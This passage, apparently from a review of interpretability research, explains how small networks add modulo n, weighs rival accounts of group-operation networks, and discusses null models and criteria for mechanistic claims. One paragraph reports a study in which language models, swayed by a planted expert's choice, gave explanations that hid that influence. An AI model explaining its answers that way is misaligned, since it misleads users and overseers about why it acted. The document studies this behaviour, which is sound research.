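Researchers can test a network that only adds small numbers on every possible input and inspect every weight, whereas in a large language model they can examine only a few of the directions that a misleading intervention might exploit. One mechanism proposed for these small networks has held up better than most of the claims so far, although it applies to fewer networks than it first seemed to.

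*Modular addition* works like adding hours on a clock, where the numbers start again at 0 after a fixed limit. Modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 7, which wraps around to 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right but still failed on the others. It got nearly all of those right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

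### Why waves are expected

Nanda and colleagues found that the vectors the network had learned for the numbers consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines. The task treats all numbers alike, since adding 1 to both a and the answer turns one correct sum into another. If the network also treats them alike, we should expect sines and cosines for that reason alone, as with evenly spaced places on a ring.

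The table of answers is also made of waves, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, though a network need not use them to calculate. Suppose a look-up table gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer a score of 0. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the score is exactly

(1/113) × [1 + 2 × the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for k from 1 to 56].

Even the logits of a network that had memorised every sum could therefore be written as a combination of waves, though all 56 frequencies would contribute equally. A description of the mechanism has to include more, such as which frequencies the network uses and how it combines them.

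### Adding angles

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number on a circle. For a frequency w, it represents a as (cos wa, sin wa) and b as (cos wb, sin wb). It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

To score a candidate answer c, it uses a third:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc.

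This last step is linear, because cos wc and sin wc are fixed weights. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Modulo 5, we can take w = 2π/5, or 72 degrees. If a = 3 and b = 4, their angles are 216 and 288 degrees, which gives the points (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The first two identities turn these into (−0.81, 0.59), the point at 144 degrees. The scores are then:

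| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The network therefore answers 2.

Modulo 113, a single frequency does not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the five frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

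### Evidence from the weights

The linear map from the network's 512 hidden neurons to its logits could have had a rank of up to 113. Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for nearly all of the map, leaving a residual with less than 0.55 percent of the map's norm.

They then examined the neurons' activity along these ten directions. The identity for the cosine requires two products with equal and opposite coefficients, and for k = 14 they found 44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb. Across the ten directions, the predicted functions explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance. This shows what the network has computed by that stage but not how it did so, because any network whose logits respected the task's symmetry perfectly would have matching coefficients. They attributed the multiplication to attention, which multiplies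 values by weights that also depend on a and b. In two of the four attention heads, this gave products of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

Their ablations, in which they removed parts of the network's activity, distinguish the network from a look-up table:

| What the researchers kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.00000024 |
| Only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
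| Everything except those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random gives a loss of 4.73. The network did slightly better with only its five frequencies, and worse than chance when the directions that carry those frequencies were removed. If we removed the same five frequencies from the look-up table, the right answer would still score 0.91 and every wrong answer would score less than 0.1.

Four more networks, trained from different random weights, each used three or four frequencies, which mostly differed from network to network. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all other frequencies reduced it.

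The explanation also revealed that the circuit was forming well before the network could add new pairs, which the network's accuracy did not show. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the losses on both training and test pairs barely moved, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to the network's performance on the training pairs. The network at 1,400 passes is a good null model because it had the same architecture and data and got the training pairs right, but hardly relied on these frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still presents this explanation as the standard account of grokking in modular addition.

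### The same circles with another algorithm

Networks that place numbers on circles can use different algorithms to add them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. A version with constant attention weights could not multiply in the same way. It also placed the numbers on circles, but it used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

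A Pizza network averages the two numbers' vectors, which gives a point inside the circle. Modulo 5, three pairs of numbers have the answer 2:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 72° | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 252° | 0.81 |

All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Doubling the direction gives 144 degrees in each case (after subtracting a full turn from 504), which is the angle for 2. The score for a candidate c is

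|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The right answer therefore scores only 0.31 for 0 and 2, whereas in a Clock network it scores 1 for every pair.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to test the constant-attention network, restricting it to one circle at a time and comparing its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula 75 percent. The formulas are so similar that the Clock formula would explain about 80 percent even in a perfect Pizza network, so a good fit is weak evidence until someone has tried a rival formula. The Pizza formula also predicts errors for numbers on nearly opposite sides of a circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. With one circle, the network's accuracy did fall to zero for certain differences between a and b, and it got only 33 percent of all sums right. With three circles, it got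 91 percent right.

When Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 percent of one-layer networks and 6 to 12 percent of networks with two to four layers passed a strict test for circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later study. The task's symmetry makes waves a natural solution, but networks do not have to use them.

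### How neurons double an angle

Neither study explained how the hidden neurons carry out their step of the computation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for Pizza networks, where the neurons have to double the midpoint's angle.

Each neuron receives a cosine wave shifted by its own phase φ and replaces the negative half with zero. A wave cut off in this way contains a component at twice the original frequency. The neuron's output weights form a wave at that doubled frequency, with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. Adding up many neurons with evenly spread phases approximates an integral:

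∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c),

where ReLU is the step that replaces negative values with zero, and φ runs over a full circle. The other components cancel, and each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve.

Cutting off a wave creates the doubled frequency even in an untrained network, but training has to match the input and output phases. In the main network studied, a straight-line fit between them had an R² above 0.99. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that with a similar match, where each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, a two-layer network with random input phases gives the correct answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

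Other recent work explains where the frequencies come from. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency it learns, which would explain why networks trained on the same task end up with different frequencies. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studied a simplified network whose inputs were built from three waves of different strengths, and found that it learned the waves one at a time, strongest first. The algorithm also appears outside transformers. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), a recurrent network computed the sine and cosine of w(a + b), with reported errors of fit below 1 percent.

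*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm. In a Pizza network that added modulo 59, neurons with frequency 15 that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to numbers 4 higher or lower, since 59/15 is about 3.9. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several frequencies together identify one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, in which the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine a number below 15. The description fits both kinds of network, but much of that agreement follows from their use of a few waves, since any wave of frequency 15 has the same spacing between peaks. The description also covers both algorithms partly because it omits their differences.

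### Rival accounts of permutations

The numbers modulo 113 form a group, and so do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects (S₅), where the order of operations matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses a *representation*, which assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the operations. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The sum of the diagonal entries is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and this sum is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the Clock is a special case of the algorithm.

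In a network trained on S₅, the group of rearrangements of five objects, Chughtai and colleagues found two representations. One assigns +1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. Together they explained 85 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponds to the product of the four-by-four matrices raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.79 that guessing gives. But the product explained only 11 percent of the variance in the relevant neurons, and Chughtai and colleagues did not fully explain how the neurons compute it.

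Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, apart from the +1 and −1. Instead, nearly every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values. One type of neuron checks whether the combined rearrangement sends 1 to 5. Suppose the first rearrangement sends 1 to position j and the second sends position i to 5. The combination sends 1 to 5 exactly when i = j. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions, then subtracts the number for j from the number for i, which gives zero if the positions match. The set of all rearrangements that send 1 to 5 is a *coset*, and 25 such checks are enough to identify any rearrangement.

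This account makes predictions that the matrix account does not. Only the difference between zero and non-zero should matter, so replacing the ReLU step with the absolute value should lower the loss. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 networks, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of both contributions left accuracy at 100 percent, while reversing only one reduced it to zero. They also argued that the ablation results of Chughtai and colleagues fit the coset account equally well, because those results show which directions matter but not what the neurons do with them.

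Both groups accept that the weights concentrate on a few representations, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies mathematically how this happens for any finite group. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts of what the neurons do in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the network's weights contain a fixed set of vectors that the matrices permute. For the four-by-four matrices of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors, the corners of a regular four-dimensional simplex. Each neuron uses one ordered pair of corners, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons.

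This account implies both earlier observations. It also explains why networks learned this representation more often than another with four-by-four matrices, which needs at least ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using cosets in the proposed way, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results support it only weakly.

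### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using a method introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A program uses an explanation of a network to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. It assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so the guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may be weak. A good explanation yields a high minimum with far less calculation than running the network on every input.

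Gross and colleagues tested the method on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs. The networks' attention gives each number roughly 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and then copies the numbers in proportion to those weights. The table gives three of the 102 kinds of proof they tried, with the length of each measured by the arithmetic operations it requires:

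| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat numbers well below the largest as a group | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Much of the saving in the second row comes from the architecture. In a transformer with one attention layer and nothing else, correct answers on certain simple inputs guarantee correct answers on the rest, whatever the weights. A short proof therefore does not always show that someone understands what the network learned. But mathematics that holds for all weights cannot guarantee high accuracy by itself, because it also holds for random networks, which get most answers wrong.

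The third proof relies more on what the networks learned, and its guarantee is much lower. The proof has to allow for small unexplained errors in different parts of a network all pushing in the same direction, though they rarely do. Gross and colleagues see this as a major obstacle to using the method on larger models.

Wu and colleagues then applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅, which has 14,400 possible inputs:

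| Explanation | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None (run every input) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| Permuted vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent, but it was close to 100 percent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with failed proofs departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. Among the 55 percent of networks without such departures, the guarantee averaged 91.7 percent. That figure is somewhat generous, since they identified the departures after the proofs had failed. Still, the failed proofs revealed gaps that were not apparent from the earlier observations, because all 100 networks had the patterns that Chughtai and Stander had each reported.

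A guarantee of zero does not refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and that theirs may have been too pessimistic. Yip and colleagues also used the method for the neurons in Pizza networks and bounded the error without running all the inputs. Their standard for success was lenient, because the error only had to be smaller than the quantity being estimated.

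*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. However, a compact proof doesn't show that an explanation is the only one, since a rival explanation might allow an equally short proof.

The circles in these networks are a generic consequence of a task that treats all numbers alike, at least when the network does too. The Clock is a specific mechanism in the ordinary one-layer transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied, and the Pizza is one in networks with constant attention. In both cases, researchers derived formulas that could have failed and found the required weights. For permutations, Chughtai and colleagues disagree with Stander and colleagues about whether the networks multiply matrices or recognise cosets. Wu and colleagues' account is a good candidate for a specific mechanism in about half of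 the networks they trained.

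## What the cases share: null models and criteria

In networks trained on modular addition, the symmetry of the task accounts for the circles but not for the way the neurons use them. The other eight cases also divide into a part that follows from simple general facts and a part, sometimes very small, that does not:

| Claim | Generic fact behind it | Null model or simpler account | What remained |
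|---|---|---|---|
| Wave-shaped principal components reveal oscillations, migrations or turns in training | If similarity depends only on distance, the components are waves | Random walks; populations that mix only with their neighbours; smooth noise | The order of items along the curve; a steady drift in ResNet's training |
| Rotating activity in motor cortex generates reaches | Neurons that peak in a fixed order trace a loop | Simulated bursts in sequence; surrogate recordings with the same covariances | Rotations stronger than in the surrogates, from a disputed source |
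| Path integration produces grid cells | Evenly spread place fields have wave-shaped components | Filtered noise; networks with other outputs | The alignment of the lattices; in brains, relations between cells that persist in sleep |
| Language models calculate with circles of days and months | Similarity that depends on distance gives waves | Word embeddings computed from word counts | Later layers that read the circle; heads that compare character counts with line widths |
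| Simplices and right angles encode hierarchies of concepts | A few points in many dimensions form a simplex; averages over nested lists give right angles | Made-up categories; shuffled and random token vectors | Concept vectors that also fit new members of a category |
| In-context learning is gradient descent | Any linear attention output can be rewritten as a weight change | Untrained networks | A real gradient step in single linear attention layers trained on regression |
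| Sparse autoencoders find concepts that a network has learned | Text is sparse, and each token has its own direction | Random networks; partly frozen autoencoders | More varied features in the later layers of trained networks |
| If changing a subspace changes the output, the network uses that subspace | One direction can separate the inputs while another controls the output | Layers with random weights; a nonsensical grammar rule | One direction in GPT-2, with known heads that write to it and read it |
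| Small networks add by combining angles | A task that treats all numbers alike favours waves | A look-up table; the same network early in training | The Clock and Pizza algorithms |

The generic fact usually explains the shape that caught the researchers' attention. The findings it doesn't explain, such as the alignment of two lattices or a match between a neuron's input and output weights, are harder to see in a plot.

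Several of the original studies included a null model that was too easy to beat. For example, Dai and colleagues used random changes, and Park and colleagues used randomly chosen parents.

### Choosing a null model

A good null model keeps the ordinary properties that could have produced a result and removes only the property the claim is about. No single null model does this for every claim, so researchers have to decide which alternative explanation they most need to exclude.

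| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes | Alternative explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled or random labels | The activation vectors and the analysis | The link between activity and the property | The analysis can fit any labels |
| Random directions of matched size | The network and the size of the change | The choice of direction | Any change of that size would have the same effect |
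| Surrogates with the same covariances | Smoothness and correlations | All other structure | Any smooth, correlated activity would show the pattern |
| Untrained networks | The architecture and the inputs | Everything training taught | The architecture and inputs are enough |
| Simpler models trained on the same data | The statistics of the data | The proposed computation | The pattern is already in the data |

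### Random labels

A probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself, even on held-out sentences, because most words in those sentences also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call this a *control task* and define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

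| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predict real tags equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn almost any tags it is given. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably prevent this. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage may therefore come from individual words being easier to identify there.

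*Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Two other papers question what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the tasks don't resemble natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through prompts and found it 74.5 percent accurate on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it the least selective method by this measure, although the study's other results suggested the opposite. The study therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random tags. The objection is reasonable, because any vector that identifies a word also determines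 the tag assigned to it.

Even with a suitable null model, the choice of score can decide the result. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the activity of autoencoder features between two conditions. The largest difference was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles of the labels. But dividing each difference by its standard deviation would have given the shuffled labels better scores than the real ones, because with shuffled labels that standard deviation mostly reflects noise from the autoencoder.

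The spread of the null scores matters as well as their average. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used both random labels and random directions as controls, and found that the two differed more in spread than in average. Suppose both controls average 0.50, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.10. A score of 0.60 is then five standard deviations above average for the first control but only one for the second.

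### Random directions

Researchers who change a network's activity along some direction often compare the effect with that of a random direction. But real activation vectors vary mostly along relatively few directions, and a direction drawn uniformly from the whole space is unlikely to resemble them. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) re-examined an apparent fault in sparse autoencoders. Replacing an activation vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving the vector the same distance in a random direction. When the study repeated the test with random directions that had the same covariance as real activations, the gap mostly closed, though the amount varied by layer.

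Matching the covariance is not always enough either. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it afterwards. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence claiming that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. That sentence made three models choose the option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the expert.

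Eftekharizadeh then looked for directions in the models' activity that encoded which option the expert had picked. In the most promising model, the directions predicted the option with an R² of 0.95. In all three repetitions, changing activity along them affected the explanation more than changing it along random directions with matched covariance. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels still produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on the expert's choice.

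Researchers also need to check the size of the change each patch makes. If two inputs differ by 5 along one direction and by 0.1 along another, a patch along the first makes a change 50 times larger than a patch along the second. A fourth model passed Eftekharizadeh's test on one measure, but the changes along the tested and scrambled directions differed in size, which weakens the result.

For whole recordings, the maximum-entropy surrogates of Elsayed and Cunningham are the counterpart of covariance-matched directions.

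### Untrained networks

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. They often look convincing because they tend to outline the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and made new maps at each stage.

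The plain gradient measures how much a slight change in each pixel would affect the output. Its maps and those from Grad-CAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, were sensitive to the new weights. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which requires no training or network. When Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit.

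Several other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness, and their maps are harder to judge. Suppose two pixels have brightness 0 and 5, and their gradients in the trained network are 2 and −3. The products are 0 and −15. If random weights change the gradients to −1 and 4, the products are 0 and 20. A map of absolute values highlights the second pixel both times because the first is black. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. Maps of absolute values from random and trained networks remained similar, but the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

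In their December 2025 paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues found similar false positives in language models. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews into a BERT model with random weights and looked for correlations between the reviews' sentiment and the principal components of each layer. Many of these correlations had p-values below 0.05. As with the salmon, this can be explained by running many tests without correcting for their number, and the correlations were too weak to remain significant after a correction. But a probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences from the random network better than chance, and correcting for multiple tests would not remove that result.

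Méloux and colleagues' test for comparing a trained network with random ones, described earlier for autoencoders, applies to any method that yields a score. It limits false positives no matter how few random networks researchers use. Researchers can save more computation by randomizing the weights of only one block of layers, or by applying a random rotation to the activation vectors.

How much of the network to randomise depends on the claim being tested. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues used Gurnee and Tegmark's place-name data to test whether the layers of Pythia-160M add to what its token vectors already contain, so they kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe for latitude and longitude had an R² of about 0.45 on the token vectors alone, and about 0.38 after they had passed through all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly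 better than the random ones, and the difference was about 25 standard deviations by the final layers. Much of the location information is therefore already in the token vectors, though the trained layers add some.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows whether training matters, but not whether the content of the training data matters. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which uses small language models to predict human brain responses to language, includes random networks to test the effect of training. Its main comparison, between models trained on simple stories and models trained in the same way on computer code, tests the effect of content.

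### Too weak or too strong

A null model is too weak if it removes ordinary properties along with the claimed structure. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studied networks trained to solve equations from physics. Such a network takes a position and a time and outputs, for example, a temperature that should satisfy the equation. The paper tested whether the hidden layers represent 25 physical quantities, such as how steeply the solution rises at each point. All 25 easily passed when compared with a null model that shuffled each quantity's values across positions and times. But shuffling also destroys smoothness, and almost any network has smooth activity, so the quantities could have passed because of smoothness alone.

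Patil and colleagues then used 20 other networks as null models for each equation, five of them untrained and 15 trained on different equations. A quantity now passed only if it did better in the network trained on that equation than in 95 percent of the null models. Thirteen of the 25 quantities passed with the best autoencoder feature, and 16 passed with a linear probe on the whole layer.

For the heat equation, whose solution is very smooth, the probes had an R² of almost 1 on every network, so hardly any result could have exceeded the null. Yet the network trained on that equation had learned to solve it with an error of 0.1 percent. Failing to beat a null model can therefore mean that the task was too easy to distinguish the result from the null. Eftekharizadeh recommends concluding only "not established" when a control fails, because the network might still use the information in a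 way the experiment could not detect.

A null model can also be so strong that it contains the mechanism. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) deliberately adjusted the strength of theirs in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested six published circuits, each a set of connections between a transformer's components that supposedly performs one task. Programmers had built two by hand, and researchers had found the other four in trained models. They measured how faithfully each circuit reproduced the full model's performance, then compared it with random circuits.

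The random circuits could be as small as the proposed one or nearly as large as the model. The circuit for the Mary-and-John task was more faithful than random circuits with up to 90 percent of the model's connections, and so was a circuit for completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. But as random circuits grow, more of them include the entire proposed circuit, and these should do about as well as it does. If a tenth of them include it, one can't reasonably expect the proposed circuit to beat more than nine tenths of them.

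Shi and colleagues also applied three strict tests. An ideal circuit should perform as well as the full model, the rest of the model should have no relevant information once the circuit is removed, and every connection in the circuit should be necessary. The two hand-built circuits passed all three tests. A small circuit that continues repeated sequences passed the last two, and one that completes the documentation of computer code passed only the last. The circuits for names and years passed none. Removing about half of the connections in the circuit for years, or about a fifth of those in the circuit for names, had little effect on faithfulness.

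Passing the first two strict tests is weaker evidence than it sounds. These tests assume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it, so a circuit can also pass because the test is not sensitive enough, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The damage done by removing a circuit is also not enough to judge it by. In the tasks with names and years, they found that replacing the whole model's activity with activity from an altered sentence did less damage than replacing only the circuit's.

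Another network trained on the same task is usually too strong a null model, because it probably has the same mechanism. If one network that uses the Clock algorithm does no better than another that also uses it, the comparison shows how widely the claim about the first network applies, but doesn't cast doubt on that claim.

### Criteria for a mechanism

The cases suggest five criteria. First, a mechanism claim must be one that could have been false of the network in question. *Evaluating Explanations* treats falsifiability as a requirement for any valid explanation of a network. The rank-one update of Dherin and colleagues fails this criterion because the formula holds for random weights and for any prompt. Training could have produced weights that don't implement the gradient step von Oswald and colleagues found, so that claim meets it.

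An experiment can fail this criterion even if it changes a network's activity. When Patil and colleagues removed an autoencoder feature from the last hidden layer of their networks, the output changed exactly where the feature was active, with a correlation of 1.000000. This had to happen because the output is a linear function of that layer. They therefore repeated the experiment in earlier layers, where the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.91. A claim can also be falsifiable but still generic. For example, the principal components of nearly any smooth recording are waves, although they don't have to be.

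The second criterion is that the effect should exceed a stated null model by an amount the researchers report. Autoencoders' interpretability scores fail this criterion against random networks, while the rotations in motor cortex pass it against the covariance-matched surrogates. Researchers should report the difference both in its original units and in standard deviations, because a small difference can still be many standard deviations, as it was for the place names in Pythia-160M. Passing this criterion does not identify a mechanism. For example, the trained model of Deutch and colleagues clearly beat the untrained ones on attention weights for SST5, but we still do not know why.

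Third, the claim should predict the results of new interventions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits that receive signals from the region, so its effect does not show what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting when and where an intervention will have an effect, and what should stay the same.

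Méloux and colleagues give an example of why the choice of intervention matters. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only A reproduces the network's behaviour, as does keeping only B, so we cannot choose between these explanations by preferring the smaller circuit. But if we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if B alone determined the output. The same experiment on B rules out A alone, so both units must be part of the explanation.

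The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks did well on this criterion because inserting "@@" disrupted the prediction as expected. The coset account of permutations did less well, since its predictions also came true in a network that could not have used cosets in that way. A prediction is more useful if it contradicts rival accounts and is recorded in advance. Patil and colleagues registered five predictions before they trained networks on three new equations. All five held, though most concerned what a probe could read rather than what an intervention would do. One was that the magnitude of the solution, which almost any network represents, would not clearly exceed the null model.

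The fourth criterion is that a claim should do better than a simpler account. In the new networks of Patil and colleagues, a linear probe could read every term of the equation the network was solving, with an R² of about 0.99. The hidden layer might have merely repeated the network's output, from which one could work out the terms, so they also tried to predict each term with a simple polynomial in position, time and the output. The polynomial had an R² of 0.81 to 0.96 for the terms that describe how a flow carries a quantity along, but only 0.36 to 0.70 for those that describe how the quantity spreads out. This suggests that the hidden layer contains more than the polynomial captures. They call the comparison indicative, since the probe had more numbers to work with than the polynomial.

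Several claims in the table fail the fourth criterion, since word counts alone can produce the circle of months and filtered noise alone can match the grid scores of Banino and colleagues' units. The motor cortex dispute is partly about whether a firing sequence is a simpler explanation or itself needs explaining.

Finally, a mechanism should shorten the description of what the network does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) connects explanation with compression, because a regularity that helps us understand data also lets us describe the data more briefly. It adds that not every compression is an explanation, since a zip file is shorter than the document but no easier to understand. The implicit weight updates for in-context learning do badly on this criterion because they require a different matrix for each token.

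The description must also cover the network's internal steps. "Add the two numbers modulo 113" is a very short and accurate description of what Nanda and colleagues' network does, but it omits the angles and frequencies the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its intermediate steps also match. The Clock algorithm has both. A compact proof can show how much of a network's accuracy such an explanation guarantees.

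*Evaluating Explanations*, by the same two philosophers, adds a related requirement that an explanation should be hard to vary. If researchers can easily adjust it to fit contrary results, its success so far means little. Researchers could easily adjust the grid spacing in networks trained to navigate, so a match with the spacing in rats would have been weak evidence.

### In defence of redescription

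A redescription can fail all five criteria and still be valuable. For example, the waves on genetic maps have a generic explanation, which is better than a more specific one such as a particular migration.

General facts can also connect findings that seemed unrelated. The same mathematics explains the horseshoes in voting records, the phantom oscillations in brain recordings and the circle of months in a language model. *Evaluating Explanations* lists this kind of unification, along with appeals to general laws, among the explanatory virtues that interpretability researchers often neglect. On this view, Dherin and colleagues could fairly regard the generality of their formula as an advantage.

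But under the same framework, an explanation of a network's mechanism must also trace the causal steps from input to output, which a general law alone cannot do. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure explains why a balloon swells in the sun, but we would still have to look inside a particular engine to learn how it turns heat into motion. In the same way, the similarity between neighbouring months explains the circle in Llama-3.1-8B, but not how the model computes which month comes six months after August.

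Redescriptions also help researchers find mechanisms. Writing linear attention as a weight change let von Oswald and colleagues work out which weights would perform gradient descent and then look for them, although the rewriting alone proves nothing about a trained model. Méloux and colleagues exempt such exploratory work from their statistical requirements because it aims to generate hypotheses. For other work, they ask researchers to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Most of the disputed claims would have been less contentious with such a label. For example, the rotations that Churchland and colleagues reported are uncontroversial as a description.

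Generic facts also have the advantage of applying to any new network with the relevant property, without further experiments, whereas a specific mechanism might exist in only one network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways a mechanism might carry over from one model to another. Parts of the second model might perform the same function, emerge at the same stage of training, occupy the same position, interact with other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the space of weights.

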